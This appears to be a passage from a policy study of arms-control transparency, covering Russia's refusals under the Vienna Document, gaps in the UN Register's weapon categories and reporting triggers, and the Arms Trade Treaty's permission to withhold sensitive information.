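In the spring of 2021 Russia again moved large forces towards Ukraine. Ukraine's ambassador to the OSCE, Tsymbaliuk (2021), put them at 110,000 troops. On 7 April Ukraine used paragraph 16 to ask for an explanation. Russia did reply, but only to say that it was not conducting any such activities, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by Rubryka.

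Ukraine then called a meeting for 10 April. Thirty-nine states took part, but Russia stayed away. In *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*, the British ambassador, Bush, quoted Russia's position that it "sees no reason for the implementation of procedures". A Russian delegate attended a meeting of all members on 14 April, but other states still got no explanation. At the end of the month, Russia maintained that it was not obliged to give one.

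The U.S. Mission to the OSCE replied that it found it hard to believe that so many troops could be below the thresholds for exercises. It also argued that the thresholds were irrelevant, since paragraph 16 has none and a state has to answer a question about unusual activity however many soldiers are involved. The second point is stronger, because dividing an exercise into parts, as Russia did in 2014 to avoid observers, cannot work against a rule with no threshold.

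Russia announced in April that it was withdrawing some of the troops. Tsymbaliuk said that, according to open sources, Russia planned to leave many of the weapons near the border, on the grounds that it would need them for an exercise in September.

In January 2022 Russia stopped accepting inspections and evaluation visits, citing the pandemic. In February, with Russian troops again massing on the border, Ukraine sent another request under the Vienna Document. This time Russia did not answer. Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up* reported that Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba asked to meet Russia and all the other members within 48 hours. Russia invaded on 24 February.

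### Russia withholds its data

Russia refused to supply its unit data for 2023 in a letter dated 16 January of that year. Konstantin Gavrilov, who led the Russian delegation to the military talks in Vienna, sent the letter to the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body that deals with these agreements. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) both give this date. They are not fully independent, because both relied on the Russian news outlet RBC, but the letter supports the date by citing events from the second half of 2022. Those events also help distinguish the refusal from Russia's suspension of inspections a year earlier, which is easy to confuse with it.

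These included the Czech Republic's decision in July 2022 to stop applying the Vienna Document to Russia, and Ukraine's announcement in November that it would not take part in the next exchange. Gavrilov argued that the exchange depends on reciprocity, and that Russia could not let its data reach countries that gave it nothing in return.

A Russian foreign ministry official gave further reasons to the state news agency TASS in March 2023. He complained that 29 countries had sent some of their notices late, that Bulgaria, Poland and France had not invited Russia to visit their bases, and that the Netherlands had taken Russia off its mailing list. He also said Western countries were using the agreement to gather intelligence for Ukraine. But he insisted Russia was not leaving: "We do not renounce our obligations".

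The complaint about reciprocity has some basis, since the Czech Republic had suspended its obligations towards Russia. But it did so about five months after the invasion, and six months after Russia stopped accepting inspectors. The fear about intelligence is easier to understand, since by 2023 Russia was at war with Ukraine, which was entitled to receive Russia's list of brigades. Ukraine had the same reason to keep its own list from Russia. European Pravda reports that Ukraine had said it would not submit data for 2023, but did so after a delay. It may have sent the data to everyone except Russia.

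Most other members continued to file, and by February 2023, 50 countries had submitted data. But the exchange no longer covered Russia's army, the one its members most wanted to know about. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) dates the decline from January 2022, when the visits stopped. This seems right, because for the rest of that year other governments could read Russia's declarations but could not visit to check them.

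Little had changed by May 2025, when the Estonian chair of the Forum wrote to Russia three times to ask for missing information. In *О выполнении военно-политических обязательств, принятых в рамках ОБСЕ*, a statement to the Forum on members' military commitments, the Russian delegate Kravchenko (2025) confirmed that Russia had not supplied its 2024 data on defence planning or its return for the Global Exchange. He repeated the argument about reciprocity and said that Russia's opponents had passed information about Russian military and civilian sites to a "third party", which had used it to attack those sites.

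Kravchenko then read out a long list of other countries' failings. He said that the Czech Republic and Ukraine had not sent Russia their plans for military activities in 2025, and that Hungary, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and eight others had been late in announcing their quotas for evaluation visits. Many of his complaints were about missed deadlines, which suggests that Moscow was still receiving a good deal of routine paperwork even then.

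In December 2025 the German Federal Foreign Office described Russia's withdrawal from implementing the agreement as permanent. It said that Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have fought each other, apply it only in part, but that states elsewhere in the OSCE area still carried out a large number of visits and other measures. A list of documents from the OSCE (2026) shows that the Forum was still meeting in late 2025, with the war in Ukraine on its agenda. Since the returns are not public, outsiders have to judge how well the exchange is working mainly from such statements, and Germany and Russia both have reasons to blame the other side. But their accounts agree that, going into 2026, Russia provides no unit data and accepts no inspectors, while most of the other members continue without it.

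### Whether the refusals were a warning

The Vienna Document arguably failed in 2022. It was meant to prevent surprise and reduce the risk of war, but Russia stopped cooperating and invaded Ukraine. The document did not allow Ukraine or any other country to enter Russia without permission. Inspections worked well between countries that did not intend to attack each other, but they were unavailable in Russia's case, where they mattered most.

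Defenders can reply that the refusal was informative. Tsymbaliuk said in April 2021 that Russia's reluctance to explain itself "was speaking for itself". A government only holding an exercise can easily say so, name the units, and invite a few officers to watch. One preparing an invasion has much more to lose from visitors, so other states can reasonably become more suspicious when a government turns them away.

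The record supports this only in part. Russia refused to explain itself in 2014 and seized Crimea. It refused in April 2021 and then pulled back some of its troops. It refused in February 2022 and invaded. If a government refuses both when it is about to attack and when it isn't, its neighbours can't tell from the refusal whether an attack is coming. Complete silence in 2022 was perhaps a worse sign than the denial in 2021, though few people would have wanted to rely on that difference at the time. Governments also didn't need the Vienna Document to know that the troops were there. In 2021, Ukraine could estimate the size of the build-up without Russia's help.

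The procedure made it harder for Russia to pass off the build-up as normal. Russia had promised to answer such questions, and Ukraine asked one with a 48-hour deadline. When Russia didn't answer, every OSCE member could see that it had broken a commitment. Failing to submit a return to the UN Register carries much less weight because reporting is voluntary.

Russia also stopped supplying data for the Global Exchange, which is some evidence that a less detailed exchange is no more likely to survive a war, even though totals are less useful for choosing targets. This evidence is imperfect because the Global Exchange also includes the coordinates of headquarters, which are obvious targets. But Russia could have sent the weapon totals without the coordinates.

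## Category definitions and size thresholds

When Russia refused to share its data, every other OSCE member knew that something was missing. But a government can also leave out a good deal without lying or being noticed, because each reporting category covers only the weapons that fit a written definition. A navy of twenty 450-tonne patrol boats armed only with guns can truthfully tell the UN Register that it has no warships.

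### What counts as a tank or a warship

Diplomats settled most of the Register's definitions in the early 1990s, and groups of government experts have reviewed them about every three years since. The table follows the United Nations experts' 2016 text, with one later addition from UNODA's current list of categories.

| Category | What counts | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | Armoured fighting vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes with a high-velocity gun of at least 75 mm | None |
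| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Armoured cross-country vehicles that carry at least four infantry soldiers, or that have a weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher | None |
| III. Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 75 mm that mainly use indirect fire | Minimum was 100 mm until 2003 |
| IV. Combat aircraft | Armed aeroplanes, including versions for reconnaissance and electronic warfare; armed fixed-wing drones | Explicitly includes drones since 2016 |
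| V. Attack helicopters | Armed helicopters with an integrated system for aiming and firing; armed drones with rotors | Includes drones since 2022 |
| VI. Warships | Armed ships and submarines of at least 500 tonnes; smaller ones if they launch missiles or torpedoes that reach at least 25 km | Minimum was 750 tonnes until 2006 |
| VII. Missiles and launchers | Missiles and rockets that reach at least 25 km, and their launchers; portable anti-aircraft missiles of any range | Includes portable anti-aircraft missiles since 2003 |

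The experts lowered the artillery limit in 2003 mainly to make the Register more useful in regions such as Africa, where armies fight with lighter guns. In the same year they added shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles because governments feared that terrorists would get them. The experts insisted that this was an exception, and the Register still excludes all other ground-to-air missiles.

Armed drones took much longer. The experts began discussing them in 2006. In 2013 they advised governments to report them under the existing headings for aircraft and helicopters, and in 2016 they added fixed-wing drones to the definition. They put off adding drones with rotors because they had seen little evidence of trade in them. Sixteen years after the first discussion, the chair of the next group to change the categories reported that its members had reached a consensus on adding drones with rotors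 too (United Nations, 2022). Any threshold for AI compute would probably need revising much faster.

Rifles, machine guns and other small arms still have no numbered category. Since 2016 governments have reported trade in them on a separate form, an arrangement diplomats call "seven plus one".

### Weapons below a threshold

The best-documented case is the medium mortar, which a few soldiers can carry and set up on the ground. Its calibre, the inside diameter of the tube, is 81 or 82 mm. United Nations experts noted in 2003 that fighters had used such mortars widely in recent conflicts, particularly in Africa, but the limit for artillery was then 100 mm. A government could have imported a thousand of them and correctly reported no imports, so its neighbours would not have learned of the purchase from its report. The limit is now 75 mm, and the same purchase would be included in the return.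 A 60 mm mortar still counts only as a light weapon, which is reported on the separate form.

Limits on range have a similar effect. A truck that fires salvos of rockets counts as artillery if the rockets are at least 75 mm wide, but the rockets count only if they can fly at least 25 kilometres. An army with 20 such trucks and 10,000 rockets that reach 20 kilometres therefore declares 20 pieces of artillery and no rockets. If it replaces the rockets with 10,000 that reach 26 kilometres, the number it declares in the missile category rises from zero to 10,000, even though the new rockets are only somewhat better than the old ones.

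The 2003 group considered lowering the limit for submarines to 50 tonnes, which would have covered midget submarines that carry only a few sailors. It also considered dropping the requirement that a small vessel's weapons have a range of at least 25 kilometres, which would have covered minelayers. The 2016 group considered a limit of 150 tonnes for all vessels. None of these proposals was adopted, so a small submarine whose torpedoes reach 15 kilometres remains outside the Register.

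A weapon that misses the threshold for one category may still count in another. In 2016, in response to a proposal to remove the minimum weight for battle tanks, the experts pointed out that a tank of less than 16.5 tonnes already counts as an armoured combat vehicle. A government that buys 50 light tanks has to report them as armoured combat vehicles, but if it leaves the remarks column blank, readers can't distinguish them from 50 troop carriers.

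### Weapons outside every category

Some equipment would not count at any size because no category covers it. If an air force with 100 fighters buys eight tanker aircraft, which refuel other aircraft in flight, it can attack targets much further away but still declares 100 combat aircraft. Military transports are also left out, although an army may need them to reach a war.

The 2003 and 2016 groups both considered adding equipment that makes other weapons more effective (a "force multiplier") or lets an army fight far from home ("force projection"). The proposals included tankers, aircraft that drop troops or supplies, command aircraft, troop-carrying helicopters, tank transporters and vehicles that lay bridges. The 2003 group could not decide how much of this equipment the Register already covered. The definition of combat aircraft includes "versions of these aircraft" that jam enemy radar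 or carry out reconnaissance, so a jamming aircraft based on a fighter clearly counts, but one based on an airliner probably doesn't, although it may do the same job.

Ground-based air defence is the largest gap of this kind. The 2003 exception made it look odd, because shoulder-fired missiles now count while truck-mounted batteries, which can shoot down aircraft from much further away, do not. Air defence was presumably left out because it protects a country without threatening its neighbours. This holds for a battery around a capital city, but less so for one that moves forward with an invading army and keeps the defender's aircraft away.

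Short-range exploding drones may have fallen into a similar gap. UNODA's yearbook for 2024 describes widespread use of armed drones in Ukraine. A drone that drops a bomb and flies home fits the definitions fairly well. One that crashes into its target and explodes resembles a missile, but the missile category includes remotely piloted vehicles of that kind only if they have a range of at least 25 kilometres. On a strict reading, an army could own a hundred thousand exploding drones with a range of 10 kilometres and declare none of them. A broader reading would count them as armed aircraft, so two honest governments could file very different returns.

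### Unlike weapons in one total

Even a weapon that qualifies for reporting may share a line with something very different. The Register's form still has a single line for long-range missiles and their launchers, so six launchers and 600 missiles appear as 606 items. Warship totals are almost as uninformative, since a 500-tonne gunboat, a submarine and a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier each count as one.

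The usual remedy is to split a broad category into separate lines. Portable anti-aircraft missiles have had their own line since 2003, and the 2016 form separates aircraft with pilots from drones. Ten fighters and ten drones therefore no longer have to appear as 20 combat aircraft. But the definition sets no minimum size for a fixed-wing drone, so a hand-launched armed drone counts the same as an armed drone with the wingspan of an airliner.

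Rules against double counting can leave large deliveries unreported. A portable anti-aircraft missile and its reusable grip and launching mechanism count together as one item. A launching mechanism bought separately also counts, but a missile bought separately does not. Suppose a country imports 50 complete sets one year and 500 extra missiles the next. It reports 50 items in the first year and none in the second, although the second delivery contains ten times as many missiles as the first. The rule makes sense if the aim is to track launchers, since a stolen missile is of little use to a terrorist without one, but it makes the reported totals a poor guide to how long an army could keep shooting at aircraft.

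### One force under three sets of rules

Calder, another invented country, declares its holdings to the Register and keeps exactly the same equipment from 2002 to 2017. The table shows what it would declare as the definitions change.

| What Calder has | 2002 | 2007 | 2017 | Declared under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tanks of 45 tonnes with 105 mm guns | 40 | 40 | 40 | Battle tanks |
| 12 tanks of 14 tonnes with 76 mm guns | 12 | 12 | 12 | Armoured combat vehicles |
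| 24 howitzers of 122 mm | 24 | 24 | 24 | Artillery |
| 180 mortars of 82 mm | 0 | 180 | 180 | Artillery |
| 10 fighters | 10 | 10 | 10 | Combat aircraft |
| 6 armed fixed-wing drones | 0 or 6 | 0 or 6 | 6 | Combat aircraft |
| 4 transport aeroplanes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 3 gunboats of 600 tonnes | 0 | 3 | 3 | Warships |
| 2 submarines of 100 tonnes with short-range torpedoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
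| 100 portable anti-aircraft missiles with launchers | 0 | 100 | 100 | Missiles |
| 8 truck-mounted anti-aircraft launchers | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

In Calder's reports, artillery rises from 24 pieces to 204, and a navy appears for the first time. A neighbour that looked only at the totals might conclude that Calder was preparing for war. If it checked the artillery total against production and import records, it would find 180 extra pieces with no recorded source, which would look even more suspicious. The drones add some uncertainty, because before the 2013 advice Calder could reasonably have read the old definition as including or excluding them.

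The change could also hide a real build-up. Suppose Calder's factories made another 50 mortars in the year when the limit fell. Its declared artillery would rise from 24 to 254, and Calder could attribute the whole increase to the new definition, although the definition would account for only 180 of the 230 extra pieces. Because Calder made the mortars at home, the other 50 would not appear in any exporter's return.

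Statisticians have a simple solution to this problem, which is to report figures under both the old and new definitions in the year of the change. If Calder did this and had bought no artillery, the old rule would still give 24 and the new one 204, so readers would know that the whole increase came from the definition. To reveal the extra mortars, Calder would also have to apply the new rule to the previous year's stock, which would give 204 for that year and 254 for the current one. This would let an honest government avoid alarming its neighbours with little extra work, though a dishonest one could still invent the earlier figure.

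### Concealment and ageing

When a return omits a weapon, the return alone doesn't show whether the government exploited a definition or simply followed an outdated one. The sizes of the weapons a government buys can provide evidence of intent. Suppose a navy ordered gunboats of 740 tonnes while the limit was 750, then switched to 490 tonnes after the limit fell to 500. Engineering needs would be unlikely to explain the change. One gunboat of 490 tonnes proves very little, because its size could be a coincidence, but a cluster of ships just below the limit that shifts when the limit changes is much stronger evidence. Russia divided its 2014 exercise into parts that each stayed below the limit for inviting observers, which was suspicious for the same reason.

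It also helps to know what a government reveals when no rule obliges it to. Between 2003 and 2016, 88 states sent the Register data on small arms at least once, although those weapons had no category and the states could have said nothing. If a government leaves its midget submarines off a return but shows them at a naval parade and lists them in a public budget, it is probably just following the definition. If it also keeps them out of its budget and denies that they exist, concealment is more likely. (Other rules let governments withhold information openly, which is a separate matter.)

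Other governments' returns can provide a further check on traded weapons. The definition of combat aircraft excludes basic training aircraft unless they are armed. If the seller reports 20 armed trainers as combat aircraft and the buyer leaves them out, at least one of them has applied the definition wrongly. An official may have misread it, but the buyer's omission looks more deliberate if the same government reports armed trainers when it sells them.

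Diplomatic positions are weaker evidence because the expert reports usually describe "a proposal" without naming who made it or who objected, and because a government can oppose a wider category for reasons unrelated to its own arsenal.

Most of the Register's known gaps seem to result from ageing definitions or compromise. The mortar limit applied to every state, and experts from many countries discussed it openly for a decade before they changed it. Armed drones were rare when diplomats wrote the aircraft definition. But a government that had no part in creating a gap may later find it useful for concealment and quietly prefer to keep it. Since the experts need broad agreement to close a gap, such reluctance may be enough to keep it open.

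### The dispute over scope

The main argument for wider categories is relevance. Few African governments worry that a neighbour will buy submarines, but many worry about rifles and mortars. In October 2025, Guinea-Bissau's ambassador, speaking for nine Portuguese-speaking countries, told the First Committee that an estimated 270,000 people were murdered with small arms in 2024, compared with about 200,000 killed in armed conflict (United Nations, *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript). *FC 2022 Update 3* (2022), a newsletter from IANSA, a network that campaigns on small arms, listed Singapore, Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, the United Kingdom, India and Türkiye as supporters of a separate category for these weapons. Senegal said that the Register should "imperatively" include them.

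Supporters also argue that the Register will gradually become outdated as warfare changes if it doesn't add new weapons. The 2016 experts noted that governments can leave out the extra information if they consider it too sensitive, since reporting is voluntary and an incomplete return is more useful than none.

Opponents of a full eighth category worry that the Register would lose returns it already gets. In 2007, just over half of the 113 returns were nil reports, which take an official a few minutes. Almost every country imports rifles, so many of the governments filing nil reports would have to collect figures from their armies and police forces, and some might stop reporting. "Seven plus one" handles this well, because a government can still file a nil report for the seven categories and ignore the other form. It is not clear that it attracted new participants. Fewer states reported in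 2021 than in 2015, though participation had been falling for years and might have fallen further without it.

Some experts also objected in 2016 that the seven categories consist of weapons an army needs for an attack, and that adding small arms would blur this focus. The argument has some merit for rifles, which almost every police force owns, but it is a bad argument against adding tankers and transport aircraft, which help an army attack at a distance and arguably fit the Register's purpose better than a lightly armoured troop carrier.

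Russia raised a different objection at the October 2025 meeting. Its representative called the Register one of the key mechanisms for transparency but was "skeptical" about attempts to expand its scope. According to the transcript, the representative recalled cases in which others had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, including to set the terms of arms embargoes. If the UN Security Council bans selling a country anything in the Register's categories, experts who agree to add a weapon for the sake of openness might also restrict its sale.

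This concern is reasonable but probably not decisive. The United Nations experts discussed it in 2016 and found that the Security Council had used the definitions in only two embargoes. They added that the Council could choose any or all of the categories each time. Russia can also veto any new embargo whose terms it dislikes. Russia does not oppose every change either, since a Russian expert sat on the 2016 group that recommended including armed drones.

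The Arms Trade Treaty avoids this problem. Its members must use national definitions at least as broad as the Register's were when the treaty took effect in 2014. Later changes to the Register therefore do not alter what the treaty requires, and an embargo could fix a date in the same way. But the treaty's minimum definitions do not change as new weapons appear unless its members amend them. Members are now arguing about which weapons the treaty should cover. *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Control Arms for the treaty's annual conference, called for "concrete mechanisms" to deal with gaps in the weapons covered and criticized recommendations that offered only "continued dialogue".

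## The moment at which a weapon must be reported

A government doesn't have to declare a weapon until the weapon reaches a certain stage, so one that fits a reporting category can be missing from every return for years. The event that makes an item reportable is its reporting trigger. If the trigger is delivery, a government that orders 50 fighters in 2025 and receives the first in 2029 can truthfully report none of them for the years in between.

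A new weapon passes through at least seven stages that could serve as triggers.

| Possible trigger | What other states would learn | Main drawback | Instrument that comes closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | That money is going into a new weapon | Many projects never produce one | UN spending report, without naming projects |
| Prototype test | That the design flies or fires | The government may want secrecy most at this point | None of the six |
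| Contract | How many the armed forces or a foreign buyer want | Governments cut and cancel orders | Arms Trade Treaty, for exports, if a state reports those it has authorised |
| Production | How many the factory has finished | Someone has to define "finished" | None of the six |
| Delivery | How many the buyer has received | Comes years after the order | The Register |
| Entry into service | How many the forces can use | The government decides when this happens | Inter-American convention, Global Exchange |
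| Deployment | Which unit has them, and where | Comes last | Vienna Document |

Early triggers give more warning but also more false alarms. The US Army spent about $7 billion on the Comanche helicopter and flew two prototypes before it cancelled the project in 2004. A neighbour that had planned its air defences around hundreds of Comanches would have wasted a lot of money. Late triggers cause fewer false alarms, and finished aircraft are much easier to count than research projects.

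States have occasionally agreed to report tests. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, mainly so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. The notice did not have to describe the missile's design.

Officials can also mistakenly report a contract as if it were a delivery. Italy's return to the Register for 2021 listed 918 armoured combat vehicles as delivered to the Netherlands. Wezeman and Wezeman conclude that Italy was probably reporting a contract for vehicles due in 2023–26.

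### The Inter-American convention

The Inter-American convention is the only one of the six instruments that sets a deadline counted from the day a weapon enters service. Members of the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted it on 7 June 1999. It took effect on 21 November 2002, according to Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar (2020), in *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls*, a study for SIPRI. It needed only six ratifications to take effect. It had 12 parties by June 2007, when an OAS resolution was already urging them to file on time. After Panama joined in 2016 it had 17, half of the organisation's 34 members. By the OAS's count, another four have only signed. The most important state that has not joined is the United States, which signed in 1999 but has not ratified.

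Parties must report their imports and exports for the previous calendar year by 15 June each year. They must also send a notice within 90 days of adding any new weapon to their inventory, whether imported or made domestically. A party that builds 200 tanks for its own army therefore has to declare them, while under the Register it could file a nil report. A party that acquired nothing must report that too, so failing to report breaches the treaty.

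Argentina's purchase of used F-16 fighters shows how the 90 days work for an import. Business Standard reports that Argentina signed a $300 million contract with Denmark in April 2024 for 24 aircraft, with the first six due in December 2025 and the rest by 2028. If the first six entered service on 31 December 2025, Argentina's notice was due by 31 March 2026, almost two years after the contract. Newspapers reported the sale in 2024, and under the Arms Trade Treaty, a government that reports authorised exports could have listed it by 31 May 2025 if it had approved the sale in 2024.

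Under the convention, an acquisition does not include prototypes or equipment in research, development and testing, as long as they stay out of the inventory. A weapon is in the inventory once it has entered service, "even for a limited period of time". That phrase matters because armed forces sometimes use equipment that is still in development. In 1991 the United States sent two unfinished E-8 radar aircraft to the Gulf War, where they tracked Iraqi vehicles. A radar aircraft of this kind probably fits none of the convention's categories, but a party that sent an experimental fighter to war would arguably have put it into service and owe a notice.

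For weapons made at home, a government can instead give notice that it has committed money for those due to join the inventory in the coming budget year. This could provide a warning some months before the first weapon arrives, rather than up to three months afterwards. But the notice covers only the coming year's weapons, so a fighter that takes 15 years to develop would still go unreported for about the first 14.

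Parties can also choose to report that they have modified old weapons. The convention has its own list of categories, copied from the Register in 1999. Changing the list takes a two-thirds vote, and the published text still has limits of 100 mm for artillery and 750 tonnes for warships, which are now lower in the Register.

This design is better on paper than the Register's, but very few states have used it. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that only eight had ever filed an annual report by mid-2020, and none appeared to have filed one for any year after 2014. OAS's *Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapon Acquisition (CITAAC)*, a web page that lists filings up to 2015, has reports from ten: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico and Peru. Even on the higher count, at least seven of the 17 parties had never reported. The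 page lists separate acquisition notices from only Chile and Brazil, all for imports, so states seem to have made almost no use of the 90-day rule for domestically made weapons, the most original part of the treaty.

The latest figures, from the end of 2022, are no better. Wezeman and Wezeman found one public filing since 2015, by Chile in 2021. The parties held a conference in April 2022, only their second in 20 years, and set up a secretariat and a committee to encourage reporting.

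This is hard to attribute to the trigger, because a request that OAS members forward copies of their Register returns did just as badly. Eight states did so for 2010, but none did for 2013 or any later year that Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar checked. Probably few governments in the region were worried enough about their neighbours' weapons to ask where the missing reports were.

### New weapons in the Vienna Document and the Register

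The Vienna Document makes deployment the trigger for reporting, but it requires some information beforehand. Every December, governments send each other their plans for deploying major weapons in the following year. They give the type and number and say whether the new weapons will add to old ones or replace them. They must also supply technical data and photographs for any new type by the time they first deploy it in the area the agreement covers.

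The first state to deploy a new type there must also show it to officers from the other members within a year. The officers can then see roughly how big it is and what it carries. States that buy the same type later don't have to repeat the demonstration.

The rules on defence planning cover changes further in the future. Within three months of approving a military budget, each government is supposed to explain its defence policy, the changes it plans to make to its forces, and its spending plans, with estimates for later years if it has them. A government could therefore disclose a plan to replace its army's tanks years before the first new tank arrives, though probably in general terms.

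The Register has no such preview. It counts an export or import when the buyer gains ownership and control, and it asks countries to report by 31 May of the following year. A weapon delivered on 2 January can therefore go unreported for almost 17 months, and one delivered on 31 December for five months. If a country orders 50 tanks and receives ten a year, its neighbours see ten imports each year but never the full order of 50.

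No rule fixes when a state should count a weapon made in its own factories. States may report these weapons in any form, so one government could count a tank when it pays for it and another when its army receives it. Data on holdings can make up for some omissions. The United Kingdom left four anti-submarine aircraft and three combat aircraft out of its reported imports for 2021, but Wezeman and Wezeman found most of them in its reported holdings.

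### The F-35 from first funding to service

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with several allies and has sold widely. The table gives the first date each stage should have affected a return, assuming every government filed in full and on time.

| Year | What happened | Where it should have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | The United States began funding the programme that led to the F-35 | UN spending report, as an unnamed part of the research budget |
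| 2000 | A prototype flew | Nowhere |
| 2001 | Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the aircraft | UN spending report, again as research |
| 2006 | The first F-35 flew | Nowhere |
| 2011 | The US Air Force received its first production aircraft | Global Exchange in 2012; also the Register, if the United States volunteered its holdings |
| 2012 | The United Kingdom received its first aircraft | Register returns for American exports and British imports, in 2013 |
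| 2015 | The US Marine Corps declared a squadron ready for combat | Nothing new |
| 2016 | Italy based its first F-35s at Amendola | Vienna Document: Italy's plans in December 2015, then a demonstration by December 2017 |

The other OSCE members should have learned of the F-35 from an official exchange about 18 years after the first funding. The rest of the world had to wait another year for the Register. Even then, the return might have listed only a few "combat aircraft", since naming the model is optional. The Inter-American convention would not have shown the American aircraft. Canada is a party and has ordered F-35s, so it must give notice within 90 days of the first one entering service.

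Later returns were not reliable either. Wezeman and Wezeman estimate that the United States delivered 50 F-35s to nine countries in 2020, but its return for that year listed none of them.

It hardly mattered that the instruments were slow to cover the F-35, because the US government published the aircraft's budget every year, Congress argued about the cost, and anyone could watch the test flights on television. But the instruments would have been just as slow to cover a weapon whose government published nothing about it.

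### Is late reporting good enough?

Diplomats could have chosen earlier triggers and mostly didn't. The best defence of their choice rests on three premises:

1. A new weapon takes many years to develop.
2. Its makers have to test it where others can see.
3. The first few examples hardly change the balance of forces.

If all three are true, a neighbour that gets official confirmation only when the weapon enters service has probably known about it for years, and still has time to respond before there are enough of these weapons to matter.

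The first premise holds for most large weapons. The F-35 took 21 years from first funding to a squadron that could fight. The premise is much weaker for changes to existing equipment. During the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers used old artillery barrels to make a bomb for destroying deep bunkers, and the air force dropped it on Iraq within weeks of the idea. Software can change even faster. If an air force installs a program that lets its 100 fighters jam a neighbour's radar, it has acquired no new aircraft, so no reporting trigger applies and its reported total is still 100. Slow development helps the neighbour only if the neighbour can see some of it, which depends on the second premise.

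Some weapons are very hard to test in secret. Satellites can detect the heat of a ballistic missile launch, and ships and radars can follow the flight. People outside an airfield in Chengdu photographed China's J-20 stealth fighter in December 2010, before its first flight and about six years before it entered service. But the United States hid the F-117, its first stealth attack aircraft, by flying it at night from remote bases in Nevada. It first flew in 1981, entered service in 1983, and remained officially secret until November 1988. For those five years, a foreign government relying on official statements would not have known that the United States had an operational aircraft designed to evade radar.

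The F-117 still had to be tested outdoors. The premise fails completely for a technology that its makers can test inside a building, where satellites can't photograph it. For example, developers can run a program for shutting down a power grid against a copy of the grid's control system, and a company can try out a new AI model on its own staff for months before releasing it.

The third premise depends on how quickly a country can go from one example of a weapon to many. Suppose a country receives two new fighters a month from January 2030, and its neighbour would be in serious danger once there were 150. The first Register return is due on 31 May 2031, when the country has 34. At that rate it will take almost five more years to reach 150. That should be long enough for the neighbour to buy air defences or find an ally, so the 17-month delay in reporting is only a nuisance.

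Now suppose the advance is a program that makes old fighters as dangerous as the new ones, and the country can copy it to 150 of them in a night. Those fighters become dangerous in January 2030, and the neighbour has no time left by the first reporting deadline. Shortening the deadline to 90 days, as in the Inter-American convention, would not help much. The same problem arises with any technology that is expensive to develop but almost free to copy.

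A few weapons can also be enough if each is sufficiently powerful. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another three weeks later. The only other atomic bomb it used in the war destroyed Nagasaki. Under a register with annual returns, the first report would have been due months after both cities were destroyed.

For technologies like these, a useful reporting trigger would have to come before they are ready to use, at the funding or testing stage. Governments have the strongest reasons for secrecy then, and they often don't know whether the project will work. A declaration at that stage would describe intentions and spending more than weapons, and other states would find it much harder to check than a count of parked aircraft.

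## Permission to withhold information

Under Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), the annual reports of the treaty's 118 members "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information". A government can legally omit the sale of a fighter on either of these grounds, even if the fighter fits a reporting category and was delivered on time.

The treaty doesn't define "commercially sensitive" or "national security" information, and a government can withhold either kind without anyone's approval. A price might be commercially sensitive because a rival manufacturer could undercut it. The number of missiles in a delivery might matter to national security because an enemy could work out how long the supply would last. A government could also cite either reason to withhold details of a sale that is merely embarrassing.

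The same article requires that reports "be made available", without specifying to whom. In practice, each government decides whether to make its report public or share it only with other members.

Most members use the ATT Secretariat's *Annual Reporting Template* (2021), a standard form with boxes for both choices. A government ticks "yes" or "no" to show whether it has withheld sensitive data, and can add an explanation. Other boxes let it make its export figures public and restrict its import figures, or the reverse. It can also give either the number of weapons or their value, which keeps the other figure secret without hiding the sale. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, gives examples of both from the reports for 2024. Australia gave the value of the combat drones it sent to Ukraine but not the number, while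 Sweden gave the number of some major weapons it exported and classified the value.

### Omitting, merging, restricting and not filing

Governments have four main ways to reveal less than they could, and they sometimes confuse one with another. *Taking Stock of Arms Trade Treaty Reporting* (Stohl, 2022) lists confusion between filing privately and excluding information among the problems members have with the forms.

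Some states have left items or figures out of their reports. Poland noted that its report for 2024 left out donations to Ukraine and imports of certain major weapons. Belgium listed Sidewinder missiles that it sent to Ukraine but not how many, and the Netherlands did the same with F-16 fighters. The Dutch government had already announced that it would give Ukraine 24 F-16s, so it was probably concealing how many had arrived by the end of the year.

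**Governments can merge destinations or types of weapon.** Norway reported that several of its exports of major weapons went to "multiple states". Denmark named the countries that it had authorised to receive armoured vehicles, but not how many each could have. If a report gives a total of 60 vehicles for three countries, each may have received 20, or one may have received 58. The form also lets governments combine all small arms into one figure. For 2023, Australia reported permits to export 5,525 small arms and light weapons to the United States without separating pistols from machine guns, although the same report lists a single vintage cannon, worth $300, that went to New Zealand.

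Article 13(3) does not mention merging. Under the members' guidance, a report should contain at least the number or value of the weapons and the other country in the deal. None of Iceland's reports has named a country, so they don't meet this minimum.

A member can restrict its report to other members, as China and Brazil have done with every report they have filed. Japan and South Korea are members, so they can read China's reports, but India has not joined and can't. Journalists and research institutes, which do much of the checking, can't read them either.

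**Filing nothing.** Grenada has owed a report every year since 2016 but had filed none of the ten by October 2025. Not filing is the clearest breach of the treaty among these practices, because even a state with nothing to report must file a nil report.

### How common these practices are

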